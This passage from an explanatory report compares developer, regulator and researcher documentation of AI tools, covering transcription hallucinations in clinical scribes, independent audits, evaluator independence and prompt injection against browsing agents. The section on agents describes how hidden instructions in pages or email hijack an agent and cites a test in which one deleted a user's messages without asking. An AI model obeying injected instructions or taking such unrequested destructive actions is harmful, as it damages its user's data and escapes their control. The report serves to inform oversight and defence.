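Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. If testing and documentation cost €100,000, an integrator with annual revenue of €2 million would spend 5 per cent of it on them, while the developer whose model it uses would spend a negligible share. The integrator may leave the market, and hospitals would then depend even more on a few large suppliers. The EU has responded by letting small and medium-sized companies use simplified technical documentation and by reducing their penalties, but White & Case points out that many of the underlying requirements remain. Exempting small firms entirely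 would be hard to justify in medicine, because a tool that omits a patient's allergy is just as dangerous when a small company sells it.

The savings from abolishing a mandate can also look larger than they are. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the American health rule will save developers $108.1 million a year. That is about $18,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. The total covers all 21 criteria that the office removed or revised, so the AI label accounts for only part of it.

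Developers also object that documentation can expose trade secrets, and Article 53 protects confidential business information. The objection is reasonable for training methods and the exact mix of data, which competitors could copy, but much weaker for the facts that deployers most need. For example, a competitor learns little about how to build a model from reading that a tool omits more allergies when three people are speaking. Disclosing this may embarrass the seller, but it doesn't reveal a trade secret. Under the EU's arrangement, authorities may see more than integrators do. This protects real secrets, but deployers have to rely on the authority to read what it receives.

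The most serious doubt about these laws is whether authorities will read the documentation they require. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own compliance, and authorities will usually examine the documents only later, if at all. Experience in New York City is discouraging. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the hiring law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

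A government that checks how AI is used can learn things it would not find on any label. Nonalgorithmic describes a trial in which Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, uses AI from six companies to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Part of the companies' fee comes from the money that refusals save. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Review by clinicians raised the figure to 84 per cent, which means they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The agency did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

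## Developer, regulator and third-party guidance on the same uses

A hospital choosing a note-writing tool in December 2026 cannot wait for the EU's instructions for use, but it can compare what developers, integrators, health authorities and outside researchers have written about such tools. The comparison may reveal facts that a seller left out and facts that only the seller supplied. An organisation can do the same for AI agents that browse the web and act on its behalf.

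### The Whisper case

Whisper is an OpenAI model that turns recorded speech into text, which is the first step in writing a note from a consultation. OpenAI released it in September 2022 for anyone to download. OpenAI's model card, *Whisper*, covers large-v3, a version from November 2023. The copy on Hugging Face is undated, and Hugging Face staff wrote part of it.

OpenAI warns in the Whisper model card that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke, probably because the model predicts likely next words while it transcribes the sound. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in the setting where it will run. The card gives no figure for how often this happens.

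In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper transcription service invents text. They transcribed 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds each, twice, in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. Invented text usually changed between runs, so the researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent of the total. About 38 per cent of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a false health condition.

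Even a rate of 1.4 per cent can add up over a consultation. Ten minutes contain 60 stretches of ten seconds, and if each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of gaining invented text, 57 per cent of ten-minute consultations would contain some. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any hospital, because products divide and clean up recordings in different ways.

The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia than for others (1.7 against 1.2 per cent) and in recordings with longer silences. Consultations also have silences, for example while a doctor types. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues,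 2026) reports 86.88 per cent on another set of such recordings. The difference shows how much the result depends on the choice of recordings.

Despite OpenAI's advice, companies built medical products on the model. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. In one transcript of the research recordings, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article does not independently confirm the study, though the reporters interviewed engineers who had found the same fault in their own work.

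OpenAI could not enforce its warning. Whisper's licence allows almost any use, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it cannot restrict a released model to its intended uses. Nabla knew about the problem and told the reporters it was working to reduce it. But a hospital that buys from Nabla has no particular reason to look up the card of a model inside the product. Some distributors also changed the wording. Microsoft writes in its catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, that people should use Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains". A buyer who read only that entry would think OpenAI had asked for care, when it had advised against using Whisper in those domains.

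### Nabla's defence

Nabla (2024) responded two days after the article, saying it had spent three years and $5 million training its own model, starting from Whisper and adding 7,000 hours of medical recordings. If the retraining worked, OpenAI's warning about the original model might no longer apply. Nabla also described software that splits each draft note into single facts and keeps only those it can confirm from the transcript and other information about the patient. This should catch false claims introduced when the note is written. It may not catch false sentences introduced during transcription, because they would already be in the transcript.

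Two days later, Nabla reported that its model had produced no invented text on the 187 recordings from *Careless Whisper*. This is good evidence that the retrained model does not share those faults. But the researchers had picked the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so a different model could pass on these and still fail on others. The same limit applies to the finding by Koenecke and colleagues that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text on these recordings. By December 2023, OpenAI's service failed on only 12 of them, probably because of an update the month before. Nabla promised to publish the code for its test, but the post contains no link to it.

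Nabla also wrote that in nine million consultations, users had never reported hallucination "as a significant issue", but users can report only what they notice. The company does not keep recordings by default, for privacy reasons that many patients would share, although clinicians can save one if the patient and the clinician's employer agree. Doctors can therefore check most notes only against their own memory of what the patient said.

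Faults in a widely used model can also spread to others. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. OpenAI did this too. According to the model card, the previous version transcribed four million of the five million hours of audio used to train large-v3. A hospital could have a tool trained on Whisper's output even if the tool's documentation never mentions Whisper.

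### Four accounts of AI-written clinical notes

The table compares the Whisper card with three other sources. The integrator is Microsoft, which sells a clinical assistant called Dragon Copilot. Its *Transparency whitepaper* on the product is undated, and its companion page on the product's uses has a 2025 copyright notice. The health authority is NHS England, which runs the English health service. The second version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is also undated, but in it NHS England promises further documents for early 2026, so it probably appeared shortly before then. ("Ambient scribing" means drafting notes from a conversation.) The independent research is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial products carried out in August 2026.

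| | Model developer (OpenAI) | Integrator (Microsoft) | Health authority (NHS England) | Researchers (Fox and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated; covers a November 2023 version | Undated paper; 2025 page on uses | Undated second version; first version April 2025 | August 2026 |
| Error rates stated | None for invented text | None | None; buyers should ask suppliers | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure |
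| Known failures named | Invented and repeated text; uneven accuracy across accents and languages | Omitted findings, invented details, trouble with noise and overlapping speech | Errors, gaps, misread context, accents, over-reliance | Missing allergies, invented identities and examinations |
| Uses advised against | High-risk decisions; recording people without consent | Replacing clinical judgment; several patients in one recording | Unapproved products; functions beyond the intended purpose | The study counts errors and sets no rules |
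| Who must check output | Nobody named; deployers should test first | A licensed member of staff, who signs | The user, before any further action | The signing clinician, guided by the list of failures |
| Monitoring after deployment | No instructions | User feedback | Regular audits, with data independent of the manufacturer's | Published method that others can rerun |
| When to stop using it | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold; pilots last four months at most | The study sets no rules |

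Only the researchers give an error rate. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three products, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, some came from an American research collection, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained after this process.

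The largest group of errors, roughly 47 distinct ones across 33 consultations, involved allergies and medication lists. In some notes the tool left out the patient's answer to the doctor's question about allergies. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to that question, and the tool recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. None of the four guidance documents from OpenAI, Microsoft and NHS England warns of invented examinations, though a doctor could easily check for them after every call.

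The rate of 31.3 per cent warrants as much caution as a seller's figure. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the notes in their sample contained a failure. The products also lacked the access to patient records that they would often have in a hospital. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the rate from 31.3 to 24.8 per cent. Two clinicians who reviewed samples upheld nearly every error, but they also upheld all the candidates that the models had rejected, so they may have tended to agree with whatever was flagged.

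Omissions are probably more common than the audit found. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that AI models do little better than chance at noticing when something is missing from a clinical note. An automated check like Nabla's, which starts from the facts in the draft, has the same difficulty noticing an allergy that the draft omits.

Sellers measure error rates but publish them more readily in research papers than in guidance. Fox and colleagues describe a study by one vendor that found invented content in 31 per cent of its AI notes and in 20 per cent of doctors' own notes of the same visits. A hospital needs the second figure because it has to compare the tool with its doctors. In another study with ties to a vendor, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47 per cent of them. This rate, like the one Pieces advertised,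 depends on the unit of counting. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall independently, about 36 per cent of notes would contain invented content.

OpenAI's recent marketing illustrates the gap between research and guidance. In January 2026, OpenAI promoted its models for medical work and named Abridge and Ambience as companies that use them to listen to consultations and automate clinical documentation (OpenAI, 2026). It reported health benchmark scores and a study of reduced diagnostic errors, but no error rate for clinical notes. The page covers newer language models, so it does not contradict the old warning about Whisper. Still, an integrator reading both would find OpenAI cautious about a model it gives away and encouraging about the ones it sells. The newer models may deserve the encouragement, and a published error rate would let integrators judge whether they do.

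### What the seller's documents do better

Microsoft's paper lists operating limits that no regulator or researcher is likely to know. According to the paper, the tool reliably records conversations between two speakers, identifying the clinician as one and treating everyone else as the other. A hospital can conclude that a child's visit with both parents needs closer checking, because the tool may attribute one parent's statement to the other or to the child. Recordings longer than 75 minutes are unsupported, and slow connections interrupt dictation. Microsoft also advises hospitals to pilot the product on a varied sample of their own consultations, a test that few of them could replace by reading.

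The same paper is much less useful on accuracy. Microsoft names the measures it uses, including the share of words the software gets wrong and an accuracy score for notes, but gives no results for any of them. It also disclaims liability for damage from relying on the output. Both choices fit a developer's incentive to limit its liability.

Microsoft's statements about Dragon Copilot's legal status conflict. Both general documents carry a notice that Microsoft's products are not medical devices, but *Meet Dragon Copilot* (gilrabbie, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, says the product is a Class I medical device in Great Britain. The law differs between countries, and the notice may have been written with the United States in mind. A British hospital that read only the general documents would still misunderstand the product's status and the duties that apply.

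Sellers also respond faster. Nabla published a defence and a test within four days of the Associated Press article, while NHS England's first guidance came six months after it, in late April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). A fast response isn't necessarily reliable, and the missing code shows that Nabla rushed, but a hospital already using the tool in November 2024 had little else to read.

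### What NHS England adds, and what it leaves to suppliers

NHS England's guidance is strongest on the topics a seller has least reason to cover. NHS England lists over-reliance among the risks, asks whether the product can handle accents and conditions such as aphasia, and tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also tells them not to accept a supplier's word on whether a product is a medical device. It says a tool that only transcribes is probably not one, but a tool that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. A hospital that followed this advice would have noticed the conflict in Microsoft's documents.

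For error rates, however, the guidance leaves hospitals reliant on the supplier. NHS England advises them to clarify what evidence the supplier has on errors and omissions, but it does not set an acceptable rate or a method for counting errors. Two suppliers could therefore give honest answers that hospitals can't compare. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend uniform methods for corporate disclosures for this reason. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that, for clinical notes, the counting method may affect the reported error rate more than the product does.

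NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, who certify themselves. It checks only that their submissions are complete and states that it endorses none of them, but a busy manager could mistake the registry for a list of tested products. Suppliers need at least Class I medical device registration. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and British manufacturers generally declare their own compliance for it. Having the documents in one place is useful, but most of the evidence in them comes from the companies.

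NHS England earns nothing from sales, but it has its own reasons to be optimistic, since it has promised savings that depend on hospitals adopting the tools. When the first version of the guidance appeared, the UK government announced that it would "encourage the use of these products" as part of a plan to shorten waiting lists. In the section on benefits, NHS England writes that the technology achieves accurate documentation by capturing detailed notes in real time, but it cites no figure. In the appendix, it warns that the same products can misunderstand context and leave gaps.

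NHS England's guidance is advisory, although some of the standards it refers to are compulsory. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England published separate advice on patient data in April 2026, with input from the data protection regulator. The guidance is still incomplete, and NHS England plans more documents throughout 2026 and 2027. Neither its guidance nor OpenAI's and Microsoft's documents give hospitals an error level at which to switch a tool off. A hospital that wants such a limit has to choose one itself, decide in advance how to count errors and use the same method every time. Otherwise a change of reviewer could move the tool's error rate across the limit without any change in the notes.

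### Agents that browse and act

A browsing agent reads web pages and email, clicks buttons and fills in forms for its user. Its best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Organisations can get advice on this from developers, government agencies and academic surveys.

Anthropic published test results in August 2025, when it began a small pilot of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one case, the agent deleted a user's messages without asking after reading an email that claimed the mailbox needed tidying for security reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model against a different, adaptive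 attacker, which it said was still a meaningful risk. Because the tests differ, the fall from 11.2 to about 1 per cent does not measure progress precisely.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers learned to prevent it by keeping commands separate from data. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, so the agency thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection. The third source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026), an academic survey of what developers had disclosed about 30 agents.

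| | Developer (Anthropic) | National agency (National Cyber Security Centre) | Documentation survey (AI Agent Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August and November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Error rates stated | Attacks succeeded in 11.2% of tests with safeguards; about 1% in a later, different test | None | None measured; 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results |
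| Known failures named | Obeying hidden instructions, such as deleting email | Confusing instructions with data | Gaps in what developers disclose about safety |
| Uses advised against | Sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information | Systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk | The survey sets no rules |
| Who must check output | The user, who approves high-risk actions | Designers, who should limit what the agent can do | Records which approvals each agent requires |
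| Monitoring after deployment | Feedback from the pilot | The organisation logs inputs, outputs and the agent's use of tools | 12 of 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit |
| When to stop using it | No threshold | Choose another technology if the remaining risk is too great | Some agents had no documented way to stop them |

The developer gives more detail than the agency on this subject. Anthropic tested its own product, published unflattering numbers and described an actual failure. OpenAI was similarly frank in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. This is weak evidence against the prediction that developers conceal specific failures, because security researchers were already demonstrating such attacks in public and both of Anthropic's posts presented the failure rate together with an improvement. The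 figures also cover only attacks, so an organisation cannot learn from them how often an agent orders the wrong item when nobody is attacking it.

The agency's advice is better on what to do about the remaining risk. Suppose an organisation's agents face 200 attacks a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The organisation should expect two successful attacks a month, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Asking users to approve risky actions helps only if they read the requests, and people who approve dozens a day will probably stop reading. The agency instead advises designers to restrict what an agent can do while it handles text from strangers. An agent that reads outside email but cannot send messages or delete files does little damage when an attack succeeds. This protection works even when users are not paying attention, but it makes the product less useful, so a seller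 has less reason to recommend it.

Most developers in the survey had published much less than Anthropic, and 23 of the 30 agents had no information on third-party testing. A customer who read only Anthropic's posts would get too favourable a picture of the industry. But Staufer and colleagues counted disclosures and did not test the agents, so an agent with poor documentation may still be safer than one with a long system card. Their survey also describes the market at the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models behind these agents.

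### Who pays outside evaluators and who gives them access

An evaluator's independence depends partly on what it needs from the company. Koenecke and colleagues needed only a service open to the public, so OpenAI had no opportunity to refuse them access or review their paper before publication. But OpenAI could change the service at any time, and seven months later most of the faults they had found were gone.

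The terms of the three products forbid reproducing their notes at length, so Fox and colleagues quoted short fragments and paraphrased the rest. The researchers had no version number for any of the products, so nobody can be sure of repeating the audit on the same software. The paper calls the products Scribe A, B and C, so a hospital cannot look up the one it uses. Fox's address is at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Composo gains if buyers think such tools are necessary, but it does not gain from the failure of any particular scribe. The team published all 618 findings, along with their prompts and software, for others to check.

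Evaluators of the most advanced models depend on developers much more. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. The lack of payment removes one source of pressure, but the need for access still gives developers influence, as OpenAI's right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

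Cotra (2026) proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then form their own view, and companies would find it harder to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra works at METR, which already tries to meet the standard she recommends. She acknowledges that the investigation METR published in August 2026, of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

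Publishing the evidence lets outsiders judge an investigation afterwards, but it does not help when a company refuses to allow one. The published reports could therefore still be a selected set, as with the Vals tests of legal tools. Cotra is also concerned with catastrophic risk, but her proposal would work just as well for clinical notes, where the evidence is easier to publish if researchers use actors instead of patients.

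### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who answer their questions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

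The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee assigned to inform an outside evaluator can still break a rule about which details to share or how to send them. Companies have good reasons for such rules, including protecting customers' privacy and preventing leaks to competitors. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, while having an interest in what METR learned. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

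Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators, ask a lawyer before replying, or leave out details they weren't asked for. An evaluator would struggle to notice this because it cannot know what employees would otherwise have said. Clear written rules on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator before work begins, would protect confidential information and leave employees less to guess about.

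### Auditors under the White House accord

The US government has asked for outside auditors too. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

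An auditor with access to internal records could find things that a researcher with an ordinary account would not see. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that produced falsely clean pollution reports in Gujarat. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, so for at least the first month, auditors may have to agree with their clients on what counts as adequate.

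Much depends on terms that the companies and the government have not yet disclosed, such as who may dismiss an auditor and whether the findings will be published. An audit of internal controls could show that a developer follows its own procedure for writing system cards. The audit would help a hospital only if the auditor also compared the cards with the developer's test results and could report a known failure the developer had left out.
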